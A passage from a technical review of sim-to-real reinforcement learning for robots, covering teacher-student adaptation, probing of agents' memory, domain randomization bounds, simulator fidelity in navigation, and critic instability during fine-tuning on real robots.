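$$z_t = g(d_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, z_t)$$

Reinforcement learning trains both parts together. A real robot cannot measure $d_t$, so a student replaces the encoder with a network $h$ that has to produce the same code from the last 15 observations, or 0.3 seconds of movement:

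$$\hat{z}_t = h(x_{t-15}, \ldots, x_{t-1}), \qquad \text{loss} = \|\hat{z}_t - z_t\|^2$$

If the two codes match closely, the student can use the teacher's policy without further training. On the robot, $h$ keeps updating the code while all the weights stay fixed.

This design reduces the ambiguity between mass and friction. Because reward shapes the code, two sets of parameters that require the same movements can share one code, though nothing forces them to. If they do, the student doesn't have to tell them apart.

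The researchers compared the student with a policy trained on the same randomized physics but without the parameters or the code. When told to run at 6 meters per second, the student reached 5.46 in simulation, 8% faster than the other policy's 5.07. On the real robot, it reached 3.81, 53% faster than the other policy's 2.49. These speeds are averages over three training runs of the student and two of the other policy. The other policy also received only the current observation, so the comparison doesn't show whether the student did better because of the teacher or because it had a history.

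The three pushes show a weakness in this design. The teacher knows the friction, so it uses the right force from the start and never needs a moderate push to test the table. The student has no history before its first push, so the loss trains it to output the average of the two codes, and nothing ensures that the policy responds sensibly to that average. A recurrent agent trained directly on reward can learn to test the table first. The weakness probably matters little for a running robot, because every step gives it information about the ground.

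Robotics researchers still use this approach. In 2025, Xue and colleagues trained a door-opening humanoid with such a teacher. In *ReDex*, Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues (2026) followed the Rapid Motor Adaptation method to train a five-fingered hand, and also randomized object physics, motor control and noise. On the real hand, the policies flipped an object in 14% of attempts and turned a screwdriver through 26% of a full rotation.

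Li and colleagues attribute these failures to badly placed or badly timed contacts and wrong forces, but found the coordination between fingers still useful. They had a person physically correct only the failing fingers while the simulation-trained policy controlled the others. A new policy, trained to imitate these episodes with fingertip force sensors as an additional input, flipped objects 86% of the time and completed 95% of the screwdriver turn. The correction data and the new sensor both contributed to the improvement, so it doesn't measure what the original policy lacked. The results still show that randomizing physics and inferring a code can leave large errors in contact, which simulators model poorly.

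### Reading the memory of a robot hand

The most detailed look inside such an agent comes from OpenAI. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used reinforcement learning to train recurrent policies to turn a block or a Rubik's Cube in one hand. They widened the randomization ranges automatically as each policy improved. A separate vision network estimated the cube's position. (A newer system, *FINGR* (2026), combines learned hand control with a conventional planner and markers on the cube.)

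To solve a fully scrambled cube, the real robot hand needed 43 successful flips and face turns in a row. With manually set randomization ranges, the policy averaged 1.8 before failing. When the ranges widened automatically, it averaged 3.8 with the same amount of training. The best policy, which trained for months on even wider ranges, averaged 26.8 and completed the full sequence in two of ten trials. The extra training may account for much of the last improvement.

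The researchers then tested whether the memory contained the physical parameters. They ran the policies in simulated environments with different physics, recorded the memory state and trained a small probe to predict from it whether a parameter was above or below its average. Guessing would be right half the time.

At the first step, the probe did no better than guessing. As the hand manipulated the cube, the probe's accuracy rose to over 80% for the cube's size but stayed between 50% and 60% for its mass. The policy that reoriented a block stored more information about mass than the one for the Rubik's Cube. The researchers suggest this is because the block policy tosses the block to flip it, while the cube policy moves more deliberately and depends less on weight.

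A finer probe sorted the cube's size into eight equal ranges, so complete uncertainty was 3 bits. Within five seconds of handling, the memory held about 0.9 bits of information about size, roughly enough to narrow eight options to four, and it gained little after that. The researchers infer that the policy stores only as much as the task requires, but the sensors may also have provided no more.

Probe accuracy for the block's size also rose with the breadth of randomization, from 68% to 75%, 79% and 83% across four block-turning policies with increasingly wide ranges. This fits the pushing example, since identifying the physics helps an agent more when the physics varies more. But the policies with wider ranges had also trained longer. Their probes may also have had an easier task if the researchers drew block sizes from each policy's own range, because very large and very small blocks are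 easier to tell apart.

An untrained recurrent network fed the same observations would be a useful control. Fingers sit differently around a large cube than around a small one, and any recurrent network retains some of that information. The policy with the narrowest randomization of the four had trained for less than a day and already allowed 68% accuracy, so the increase from 68% to 83% is better evidence of learning than the 83% itself.

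### Erasing the memory and changing the physics

A probe cannot show that the policy uses the information it detects, so Akkaya and colleagues also interfered with the agent during 10,000 simulated trials of 50 cube flips each. Without interference, the first flip took the longest, and the time per flip then fell by about 1.6 seconds to about four seconds. They measured time only in trials that reached 50 flips, because otherwise trials in harder environments would have dropped out early and made the agent appear to improve.

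When they erased the memory state after the tenth flip, the next flip took much longer, and the agent then sped up again. The physics had not changed, so the slowdown came from losing the memory. This is stronger evidence that the agent uses its memory than Dai and colleagues' frozen-memory test, because it also shows the agent recovering as the memory refills. However, erasing the memory removes everything in it, including any record of the movement in progress, which may explain some of the slowdown.

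In another test, the researchers kept the agent's memory and changed the physics. The agent slowed down again, and it failed more often than it had after its memory was erased. The researchers attribute this to the agent still acting on what it had learned about the old physics. But suddenly changing the size or weight of a cube in mid-grip could cause a drop regardless of what the memory contained. Giving the agent a memory recorded under different physics, without changing the current physics, would separate the two causes.

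They also disabled a random finger joint partway through. Failures jumped and then became less frequent, but the agent never did as well as one whose joint had been broken from the start. The first agent may have settled on an estimate that was hard to revise, or may just have had less time with the broken joint.

The tests on the real hand were much less formal. The researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy still managed several flips and turns in each case, but the researchers did not measure how much its performance dropped. They noticed that the hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, or after being stuck on one face for a while. They suspect that the policy's memory did not yet contain information about the cube's physical properties early in the trial, and had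 lost it by the time the hand had been stuck for a while.

### When randomization provably works

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, prove how much reward such an agent can lose in reality. They consider $M$ simulators with different physics and assume that one of them matches the real environment exactly. Each training episode uses one of the $M$ at random, and training finds the policy with the highest average reward among all policies that can use their history. The gap is

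$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$ is the policy's expected total reward over an episode of $H$ steps and $V^{*}_{\text{real}}$ is the best possible total for an agent that knows the real physics. The proof also assumes that the agent can recover from anything, so that it can get from any state to any other in an average of $D$ steps or fewer. Then

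$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = O\big(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\big)$$

If an episode becomes 100 times longer, this bound grows only a little more than tenfold, so the loss per step shrinks. When every pair of simulators differs noticeably in the outcome of at least one action, the bound grows more slowly, as a power of $\log H$. Without memory, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to episode length. In the pushing example, the agent without memory loses 0.4 points per push, or 40 points over 100 pushes, while the agent with memory loses 0.4 points in total, however many pushes there are.

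One step of the proof bounds the randomized policy's loss in each simulator. Suppose some policy loses at most $C$ in every simulator. The randomized policy has the highest average reward, so its average loss is also at most $C$, and its losses across all $M$ simulators add up to at most $MC$. Because no loss can be negative, its loss in any single simulator, including the one that matches reality, is at most $MC$. The rest of the proof constructs a policy that learns about the physics as it acts and has a small $C$.

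In practice, randomization draws from continuous ranges, which contain infinitely many simulators. For this case, Chen and colleagues require that some share of the simulators behave almost like the real environment, and they divide the main term of their bound by that share. Widening the ranges so that the share falls from 10% to 1% makes that term ten times larger, other things being equal. The experimental arm that failed on plain visuals in Dai and colleagues' study had a similar problem, since its training rarely included scenes like the test.

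Chen and colleagues' theorem relies on strong assumptions that don't hold in practice. Training never finds the perfect policy, no simulator setting matches a real robot exactly, and a hand that drops its cube or a robot that falls cannot easily return to where it was. They prove that without the ability to recover, the loss can again grow in proportion to the length of the episode. The theorem explains why memory and variation work together, but it doesn't predict how well a particular robot will do.

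### A walking robot that needed no randomization

In the pushing example, randomization without memory leads to the moderate push, which is safe on both tables but not the best choice for either. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar effect in walking robots, where unnecessary randomization can make a policy overly cautious without making it much more robust. Margolis and colleagues found a related drawback in simulation, where training on rougher ground reduced the range of speeds and turns their robot could manage on flat ground.

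Xie and colleagues trained a four-legged robot called Laikago to trot and pace without randomizing its physics. The policy, a small network without memory, worked on the real robot immediately. While trotting, the robot could carry an extra 9 kilograms on average in simulation and 10 in reality. While pacing, it could carry an extra 20 kilograms in simulation but only 8 in reality. Both gaits tolerated a delay of about 16 milliseconds on the real robot, whose normal delay was under 4. For safety, the researchers tested only one policy per gait on the real robot.

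Earlier researchers had reported that policies for the same robot and similar gaits failed to transfer directly. Xie and colleagues trace the difference to two design choices. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, which the earlier policies did not, and their motors responded less stiffly to position errors. They report that with the earlier choices, randomization alone did not make policies transfer. They recommend randomizing only the parameters found to cause failures in simulation.

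The network had no memory, but the robot still relied on past measurements, so this doesn't show that it could do without a history. Its velocity estimate came from a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements over time, which an engineer had designed rather than the robot learning it in training.

These results also differ from those of the puck-pushing arm, where training with a fixed delay reduced success to 29%. Both findings can hold if randomization helps mainly when the real robot differs from the simulator by more than an ordinary policy can tolerate. Xie and colleagues had a well-measured robot performing moderate gaits, and they warn that galloping or jumping might be different. The Mini Cheetah's sprint is one such case, but Margolis and colleagues randomized the physics for every policy they compared, so their results show that adapting to varied physics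 helps, but not whether the variation was necessary.

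## Physical detail, transfer to real robots and the contents of the agent's memory

Engineers can try to make a single simulator more accurate instead of varying its physics, as dynamics randomization does. The evidence from navigation robots is mixed on whether more detail helps. It comes from reinforcement learning agents, most of which researchers also tested on real robots.

### How small errors add up

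Suppose a policy is already fixed and runs in both the simulator and reality, with the same rewards, between 0 and $R$ per step. Let $\varepsilon$ be the simulator's largest total-variation error, which is the most it ever misjudges the probability of any set of next states. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the simulator is never off by more than one percentage point. The policy's value $V$, its expected total reward with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$ per step, then satisfies

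$$|V_{\text{sim}} - V_{\text{real}}| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This is because no policy can collect more than $R/(1-\gamma)$, the value of earning $R$ at every step forever. An error at one step therefore changes the expected value of all later rewards by at most $\varepsilon$ times that amount, discounted by one step, or $\gamma\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)$. The same error can happen at every step, so summing over the discounted steps multiplies this bound by another $1/(1-\gamma)$.

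For $\gamma = 0.99$, the maximum value is $100R$. An error of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ allows a difference of $9.9R$, and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ allows $99R$, which is almost the maximum value.

Losses of roughly this size can occur if mistakes are permanent. Suppose a robot earns $R$ at every step in simulation, but in reality has a 1% chance per step of getting stuck for good and earning nothing more. Its value is $100R$ in simulation and about $50R$ in reality. If the chance is 0.1%, the real value is about $91R$, a loss of $9R$, which is close to the bound of $9.9R$.

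The bound is less useful for grading simulators, because total variation counts all wrong predictions as equally wrong. If a simulator always moves the robot 25.0 centimeters and the real robot always moves 25.1, the predicted and actual distances never match, so the error $\varepsilon$ is 1. The bound is then meaningless, although a robot that can see where it is going would easily correct for a millimeter.

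Training makes this worse because it compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest simulated reward, which favors policies that the simulator overrates. Suppose 100 policies are equally good in reality, and the simulator's errors shift each score at random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the top policy will score about 12.5 points higher than it should. Reinforcement learning also adjusts the policy to increase its simulated reward, so it can push the policy toward behavior that exploits the errors, as it did with sliding along walls.

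If the simulator's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most $B$, the policy with the highest estimate can be up to $2B$ worse in reality than the best one available. The loss reaches $2B$ when the simulator overestimates the chosen policy by $B$ and underestimates the best one by $B$. More physical detail reduces this risk only if the added detail is accurate, since the agent can learn to exploit errors in it too.

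### Simulated legs and simple motion

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) tested whether simulating physical detail helps, using three four-legged robots: Unitree's A1 and AlienGo, and Boston Dynamics' Spot. They trained agents to reach given coordinates in two simulators, Habitat and iGibson. Once a second, the agent received a depth image and the goal's relative position, and chose its forward, sideways and turning speeds.

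With simple motion, the simulator calculated where those speeds would take the robot in one second and put it there, or left it in place if it would hit something. With detailed motion, a simulated leg controller converted the speeds into joint torques 240 times a second, and a physics engine computed the forces on the robot's body and feet.

The researchers trained three agents per setting for three days each on eight graphics cards, then tested them in 1,100 simulated episodes. The agents trained with simple motion did better in nearly every comparison, even when the test used detailed motion. For A1 in iGibson, agents trained with simple motion succeeded 62.1% of the time when tested with detailed motion, compared with 24.2% for agents trained with detailed motion.

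The real-world test used only Spot. Each agent attempted five routes through an office lobby, which gives 15 episodes per row of the table. The routes averaged 10 meters. A near-collision means the robot came within 20 centimeters of an obstacle.

| Motion in training | Simulator | Success on Spot | Path efficiency | Near-collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Habitat | 40% | 28.2% | 41.2 |
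| Detailed | iGibson | 67% | 46.6% | 12.9 |
| Simple | Habitat | 100% | 82.7% | 3.1 |
| Simple | iGibson | 100% | 83.2% | 4.5 |

### Too little practice or the wrong physics

Truong and colleagues give two explanations for these results. One is that detailed simulation is slow, so the agent gets less practice. The other is that the agent overfits to physics that the simulator gets wrong.

For A1 in Habitat, the agent trained with simple motion got about 500 million steps of practice in three days, while the agent trained with detailed motion got about 50 million in seven. The agent trained with simple motion did 12 points better, even when tested with detailed motion. But the researchers also say that they trained both agents to convergence. If the agent trained with detailed motion had really stopped improving, more practice might not have helped it. Comparing the agents after equal numbers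 of steps would isolate the effect of the physics, but Truong and colleagues argue for comparing them by training time, because that is what limits engineers in practice.

As evidence of overfitting, they report that A1 agents trained with detailed motion in Habitat succeeded 49.8% of the time there but 22.3% in iGibson. However, both simulators use the same physics engine, Bullet, so it is unclear what the agents overfitted to. The agents' speed on Spot is better evidence. Those trained with detailed motion chose lower speeds, and the researchers point out that fast walking could be unstable in simulation but not on the real robot. The agents seem to have kept walking slowly on Spot because of an instability that existed only in simulation.

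Overfitting can't explain all the failures on Spot, because the agents trained with detailed motion already did poorly in simulation. In a simulated copy of the lobby, they succeeded 60% of the time if trained in Habitat and 20% if trained in iGibson. The iGibson agents did much better on the real robot. Low scores in both places suggest that the agents had learned the task badly, which fits the lack of practice better than overfitting.

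The leg controller may also have made the task harder to learn. Truong and colleagues report that the controller used in training followed speed commands rather poorly on some robots. Nobody has tested this, but an agent may learn less from each step when the robot often doesn't move as commanded, much as agents without sliding learned little while stuck against walls.

The simple simulator is therefore only partly "lower fidelity". It leaves out legs, feet and friction, but the policy never controls these. The policy chooses a speed, and Spot's built-in controller moves the legs. Assuming that the robot moves at the chosen speed may have been closer to Spot's behavior than simulating legs that didn't produce that speed. The researchers acknowledge that this shortcut would not work for learning to walk or to handle objects with fingers, where the policy has to deal with contact directly.

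### A motion model fitted to the robot

The assumption that a robot moves exactly as commanded is less safe when the robot moves fast and chooses its next action without stopping. *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments* (Bono, Poirier and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with Rookie, a wheeled robot that travels at up to one meter per second. Three times a second, the agent picks one of 28 combinations of forward and turning speed. By the time a command takes effect, the image it was based on is about a third of a second old, so the agent has to anticipate its own movement.

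Habitat normally changes the robot's speed instantly. The researchers added a small model of how Rookie speeds up and slows down, which updates 30 times a second:

$$\dot v_{k+1} = \dot v_k + \Delta\big[f^2(v^* - v_k) - 2\zeta f\,\dot v_k\big], \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + \Delta\,\dot v_{k+1}$$

Here $v^*$ is the commanded speed, $v_k$ the current speed, $\dot v_k$ the acceleration and $\Delta$ the length of an update, 1/30 of a second. The number $f$ sets how quickly the robot responds, and $\zeta$ sets how strongly the model damps its motion to prevent overshooting. The model has separate values of $f$ and $\zeta$ for acceleration and braking, and for driving and turning, which makes eight numbers in total. The researchers fitted all eight to recordings of the real robot. The model includes no masses, forces or friction.

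With illustrative values of $f = 5$ and $\zeta = 1$, a robot that starts from rest with a command of one meter per second reaches only 0.54 meters per second by the next decision and travels 9 centimeters. It would travel 33 centimeters if its speed changed instantly.

Bono and colleagues compared agents trained with and without this model. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with an improved agent in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*. In the table, "fixed steps" means the usual four actions, such as moving forward 25 centimeters, and the last column gives success on the real robot.

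| Study | Motion in training | In the training simulator | In the simulator with fitted motion | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bono and colleagues | Fixed steps | 92.7% | 58.2% | 15% |
| Bono and colleagues | Instant speed changes | 98.0% | 0.8% | 20% |
| Bono and colleagues | Fitted motion | 97.4% | 97.4% | 40% |
| Janny and colleagues | Fixed steps | 91.6% | 29.1% | 0% |
| Janny and colleagues | Instant speed changes | 98.3% | 27.6% | 10% |
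| Janny and colleagues | Fitted motion | 97.6% | 97.6% | 92.5% |

All six agents mastered the simulator they trained in, so success there is almost no guide to performance on the real robot. Bono and colleagues' real-world results come from 20 episodes per agent, so the difference between eight successes and four or three could be chance. The repetition is much more convincing because the agent trained with fitted motion succeeded in 74 of 80 episodes, while the other two succeeded in two of 20 and none of 20.

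The rise from 40% to 92.5% between the studies has several causes. Janny and colleagues trained for 500 million steps instead of 200 million, changed how the agent receives angles, and varied the camera images during testing, which alone raised success on the real robot by about 15 points. They also counted a real episode as successful if the robot stopped within a meter of the goal, while the earlier study required 20 centimeters. NAVER LABS Europe, the laboratory behind both studies, claims "near-perfect navigation in unseen buildings" in *Out of the box robot navigation and spatial AI*, but the 92.5% result supports that claim for only one building.

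The agents without fitted motion also scored very differently in the two studies. With instant speed changes, the agent scored 0.8% in one and 27.6% in the other on what should be nearly the same simulated test. Fitted motion clearly helps with this robot, but it's unclear by how much.

### Calibration and detail

Truong and colleagues got better results by leaving physics out, while Bono and colleagues got better results by adding a model of how the robot responds to a speed command. The two findings are compatible because the added model is also very simple and does not simulate the robot's wheels or motors.

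Truong and colleagues also improved their simple simulator with measurements from Spot. They sent the robot random speed commands in an empty room, recorded the speeds it reached and fitted a bell curve to the errors. They did this with 6,000 commands that each used a single direction, then with 6,000 that combined directions. Spot's success rate was already 100%, but training with noise based on these errors raised its path efficiency from 82.7% to 87.8% and 88.8%, respectively.

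In both studies, a few numbers measured on the real robot improved a simple simulator. Neither study calibrated a detailed simulator to its robot or deliberately fitted a simple one to the wrong robot, so it is still unclear whether calibration generally matters more than detail. The results support the narrower conclusion that a simulator for an agent that outputs speeds should reproduce how the real robot responds to speed commands. *EIDA* (2026) follows the same approach, learning a particular robot's response to commands for use in training, and reports benefits on a physical four-legged Go2.

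The studies disagree about how well simple motion works without calibration. Agents trained with it reached 100% success on Spot, while agents trained with instant speed changes almost always failed on Rookie. One likely reason is that Spot moved at no more than half a meter per second and received one command per second, so it had more time to reach each commanded speed. Testing one robot at both robots' decision rates would help settle this.

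Janny and colleagues measured how much miscalibration matters by changing the motion model after training, in simulation. Since a change in damping is hard to compare with a change in top speed, they converted each change to a distance. They replayed the same five seconds of commands in the original and altered simulators and averaged the gap between the two paths:

$$D = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t,k}\|p_{t,k} - \bar p_{t,k}\|$$

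Here $p_{t,k}$ and $\bar p_{t,k}$ are the robot's positions in the two simulators at step $t$ of command sequence $k$, with $T = 15$ steps and $K = 1{,}000$ sequences. The researchers consider gaps of up to half a meter comparable to the difference between their simulator and the real robot.

They then trained another agent on varied motion and gave it the true motion parameters, an idea borrowed from Rapid Motor Adaptation. When the changes shifted the path by up to half a meter, this agent outperformed the original by 29 points for changes in response time, 23 for damping and 3 for top speed. Calibration therefore seems to matter much more for how quickly the robot responds than for its top speed. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of knowing the parameters from the benefit of training on varied motion.

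The agent also tolerated some mismatches between training and the real robot. In training, it always received its images 333 milliseconds before its decision took effect. Janny and colleagues tested delays from 325 down to 130 milliseconds on the robot, and it succeeded in at least 13 of 14 episodes at each delay.

Errors in motion can matter more than errors in vision. In *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots*, Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021) added noise to a simulated copy of a building where they had also tested a real robot. Most kinds of camera noise hardly affected the agent, but motor noise often lowered its performance to the real robot's level or below.

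### A map built without sight

An agent that has to predict its own movement needs some record of where it is and how it has been moving. The clearest evidence that navigation training can produce such a record comes from Wijmans and colleagues, who transplanted the memories of blind agents into a second agent, which could then take shortcuts. Their experiments were only in simulation.

Their path efficiency of 62.9% is high for agents that can't see. A traditional "bug" algorithm heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it can continue. Even when given the better direction, left or right, at each wall, this algorithm reached only 46%.

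The second agent did equally well with the transplanted memory when it had to return from the goal to the starting point. A list of the first agent's moves would be harder to use in that direction, so the result suggests that the memory describes the layout of the space.

Memory accounts for only part of the improvement. The second agent's path efficiency was 22 points higher than the first's, but only 13 points higher than that of the control agents, which had received no useful memory. The other nine points must come from something else, perhaps the second agent's own training.

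The memory is also selective. Wijmans and colleagues trained probes to recover where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier, and the probes made larger errors on detours that looped back. The agent seems to keep what it needs to reach the goal and lose the rest, which may explain why the second agent could skip the first agent's detours.

The simulator's simplifications may have made such a memory easier to learn. A forward command normally moves the agent exactly 25 centimeters, and its sensors report its position without error, so any shorter movement indicates a collision. This makes it less surprising that a probe could detect collisions so accurately. On a real robot, a wheel slipping on carpet could produce the same reading, and errors in estimated position would build up and distort the robot's map. Wijmans and colleagues note that they didn't study motor noise, and since all their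 agents trained with the same physics, their results don't show how fidelity affects memory.

### When a real robot uses its camera

Sadek and colleagues gave their agents a color and depth camera and a continuously updated direction to the goal, and ran them on a small wheeled robot in a 19th-century castle and a modern office. To find out when the camera affected the agent's decisions, they used Grad-CAM, a method that calculates how strongly the chosen action's score would respond to small changes in the encoder's last convolutional features.

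When cardboard boxes blocked the way, the camera's influence peaked as the robot approached them and declined as it went around. The agent largely ignored the same boxes when they were off to the side. On an L-shaped route, the camera had little influence on the straight part and much more as the robot looked for the turn. The influence of the goal direction stayed fairly constant.

This pattern makes sense, because the agent needs only the goal direction until something is in its way. But the evidence is a few example episodes, and Grad-CAM measures only the influence of the current image. If that influence is low, the agent may be ignoring its surroundings or relying on a memory of earlier images.

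Sadek and colleagues compared agents trained in different buildings but did not compare levels of simulator fidelity. Agents trained on 72 scanned buildings and then fine-tuned on a scan of the test building succeeded in 20 of 21 real-world episodes. Without fine-tuning, the agent succeeded in all 11 episodes in a castle but only 5 of 10 in an office.

### What a fast robot remembers

Janny and colleagues tested agents' memory and ran 262 episodes on the real Rookie robot. Only the tests that include both an agent trained with instant speed changes and one trained with fitted motion can show an effect of fidelity. These are the measurements of success rate, the tests with altered motion models and the analysis of sensor importance. The tests of future position, local maps, memory erasure and expected reward cover only the agent trained with fitted motion.

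The agent trained with instant speed changes did badly whenever the simulator used realistic motion. Both agents were most sensitive to errors in odometry, the robot's running estimate of its position based on wheel rotation. The agent trained with fitted motion was almost as sensitive to changes in response time and damping.

The researchers interpret this as a learned version of a Kalman filter, in which the agent predicts its next position from its commands and then corrects the prediction with its sensors. The results fit that interpretation, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that the agent has learned when to brake for a particular robot. Such an agent will do badly if the braking changes, whether or not it predicts its position.

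The paper measures each sensor's importance with Shapley values, which average how much an input contributes across different combinations of the other inputs. The agent relied mostly on odometry and on distance measurements from its depth cameras, and much less on the color camera. The paper gives results for both agents but doesn't discuss whether fidelity changed how much they relied on each sensor.

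### Predicting the robot's next few seconds

Janny and colleagues looked for a motion model inside the agent by training a linear probe to predict the robot's path over the next 20 steps, a little over six seconds, from a single memory state. The probe's average error in new simulated buildings was 0.77 meters. The robot can travel more than six meters in that time, so the memory must contain information related to where it will go.

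This information need not be a plan. The agent's inputs include its current position and speed, so a probe could predict much of the path by assuming that the robot keeps going. Comparisons with that simple prediction and with the memory of an untrained network would show how much the agent had learned, but the paper includes neither comparison.

Another probe reached an error of 0.44 meters, but it also received the goal and the action the robot took just before each predicted position. For all but the first position, the robot hasn't yet taken that action when the probe reads the memory. The lower error therefore doesn't show that the memory itself contains a better plan, and 0.77 meters is the figure to use as evidence about the memory.

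### Local maps and forgotten routes

A different probe reconstructed a map of the three-by-three-meter square around the robot. The researchers trained it only on memory states from simulated buildings, then used it on states recorded from the real robot. The resulting maps matched the real building well, even around doors and glass walls, which suggests that the agent represents nearby space similarly in simulation and in the real world.

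This isn't necessarily a record of places the robot has left. Much of such a small square is within range of the depth cameras, so the agent could represent it without remembering anything. The result is therefore compatible with that of Wijmans and colleagues, who looked for a map of the whole route and didn't find a conclusive one in agents with a depth camera.

Erasing the agent's memory is a better test of whether it uses its history. When Janny and colleagues did this on the real robot, the success rate was 85% with erasure every 30 seconds, 80% with erasure every 10 seconds and 75% with erasure every 3 seconds. The robot tended to get stuck because it could no longer remember where it had searched. Without erasure, the agent succeeded in all 14 episodes of the comparison test, but it succeeded in only 92.5% of episodes when tested over 80, so the true loss from erasing every 3 seconds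 is probably smaller than 25 points.

In all these runs, including the comparison, the researchers also erased the agent's memory once, when the robot came within two meters of the goal. Without this erasure, the success rate was only 40%. The researchers believe erasing the memory keeps the agent from stopping too early. But whenever they erased it, they also restated the goal's coordinates relative to the robot's current position, so the new coordinates may have helped more than the erasure.

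A memory trained in simulation can also mislead the agent. Bono and colleagues noticed that if their robot's first attempt at a doorway failed, it gave up too quickly and looked for another route. They suspect that the agent had learned to remember any blocked passage as permanently closed because temporary blockages were rare in simulation. In all their real-world tests, they erased its memory every ten seconds, which made it give up less often. They suggest adding temporary blockages to the simulator in future work, which would test their explanation.

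### Short plans and dead ends

A part of the network called the critic uses the same memory to estimate future reward, and its estimates give some indication of the agent's longer plans. Janny and colleagues examined one real-world episode in which people were blocking a door. The estimate fell as the robot tried another route and became negative when the robot failed to get past some glass panels. It then rose sharply as the robot turned back.

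The estimate evidently reflected more than the next step, but a single episode chosen afterward is weak evidence of planning. The jump could mean only that the robot was now facing a direction that usually leads to reward, not that the agent had compared routes before turning.

The researchers also compared the agent's choices in 60 real episodes with those of a conventional planner that had a floor plan of the building. The agent's choices matched the planner's at doors and other bottlenecks, where a good decision depends mostly on what is close by. The agent failed every time on one route that was much longer than the straight line to the goal.

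They found no evidence of correct long-term plans and describe a kind of "tunnel vision". In one episode, the robot turned into an area that was visibly closed off from where it had started. It usually found its way out of such dead ends and reached the goal, so its success rate (92.5%) was much higher than its path efficiency (61.1%).

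## Whether simulator-trained features survive training on real data

Bono and colleagues' robot had learned in simulation to give up too quickly on doorways, and they worked around the habit by erasing its memory every ten seconds. Further training on the real robot can correct such habits, but it can also destroy useful things the agent had learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

The evidence on forgetting comes from reinforcement and imitation learning on real robots, and from one early study of video games. Most of it measures performance rather than the features inside the network.

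### How a wrong value estimate damages a good policy

Fine-tuning on a real robot often updates both the policy and the critic, the network that estimates future reward. The critic learns from recorded experience, and each policy update then increases the probability of actions for which the critic estimates high reward. A critic trained in simulation can give wrong estimates on the real robot, because familiar actions have different results and the robot ends up in situations that were rare in simulation.

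Suppose a small car learned to park in a simulator where it almost never skidded. On a real floor, it skids and ends up sideways. Braking would now earn 6 points, and the critic happens to estimate 6. Steering hard would earn 2, but the critic estimates 9. The next policy update makes hard steering more likely, so the car skids more often and reaches more situations where the critic's estimates are poor. Data from these skids would eventually correct the critic, but by then the car may no longer be able to park.

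In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026) call this a "downward spiral". They reproduced it by training a simulated race car, then slightly changing how the car moved. Under soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm of this kind, the car's performance fell while the critic began to overestimate rewards in many situations. With the training changes the researchers recommend, learning was stable and most of the critic's errors stayed close to zero.

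### Letting the critic adapt first

Their main recommendation is to update the policy less often than the critic, and in smaller steps. The argument starts from the critic's error $e$, the difference between its current weights and the weights that would best fit the current policy and data. If every critic update leaves at most a fraction $q$ of that error, then $M$ updates leave at most $q^M\|e\|$. When the policy next takes a step of size $\beta$, the remaining error distorts the step by at most

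$$\beta\, c\, q^{M}\, \|e\|$$

where $c$ is how strongly errors in the critic affect the policy's update.

If $q = 0.9$, 90% of the error remains each time when the policy changes after every critic update, but only 12% remains when it changes after every 20. Making the policy's steps 30 times smaller reduces the bound by another factor of 30, although it also slows the policy's learning. The formula is an approximation that holds when the critic is already near its best weights, so it estimates the damage poorly after a large jump from simulation to reality.

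The error also depends on how abruptly the data changes. If real data suddenly replaces simulated data, the best-fitting weights jump and the critic is left far from them. Keeping some simulated data in the mix makes the best-fitting weights move more gradually.

To test these ideas, As and colleagues carried out more than 100 training runs on three real robots. A Franka arm had to lift a cube guided by a camera, a four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow speed commands, and a race car had to park. All three policies did worse on the robots than in simulation. The arm found the cube but often failed to grasp it, and the car overshot its parking spot. The Go1's gap was partly deliberate, because the researchers had trained its policy on a narrow range of speeds to leave room for improvement.

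When the policy and critic updated equally often and at the same learning rate, training was unstable and performance didn't improve. With one policy update for every 20 critic updates and a lower learning rate for the policy, all three robots improved, and the arm succeeded almost every time after about ten minutes of training. The test changed the update frequency and the learning rate together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

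Some of the robots also benefited from a warm start, in which the simulator-trained policy collects a few episodes on the real robot before any updates begin. Without it, performance dropped noticeably on the Go1 and the car, while the arm learned well either way.

In the main test of retained data, the researchers reused real data from earlier training runs, and each robot learned better as this data accumulated. In a smaller test, they instead kept data from the simulator, which made up half of the training data at first and was phased out over five episodes. This also made learning faster and steadier, so the simulator data helped at the start even though it was wrong about the real robot's physics.

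Another response to forgetting is to transfer exploration policies instead of the task policy. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) train a set of exploration policies in simulation, then learn the task from the varied data these policies collect on the real robot. Exploration should still work despite larger simulator errors, because interacting with an object in some useful way requires less precision than completing the task. In six real trials of pushing a puck with a Franka arm, their method succeeded every time, while transferring the task policy never did.

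They also prove that the exploratory policies help in environments whose transitions have a simple linear structure. When the simulator is too inaccurate for direct transfer, simple learning methods can need exponentially more real data without these policies than with them. In this case, simulation gives the robot a way to gather experience, and the robot learns to solve the task from real data.

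### Freezing the old network and adding a new one

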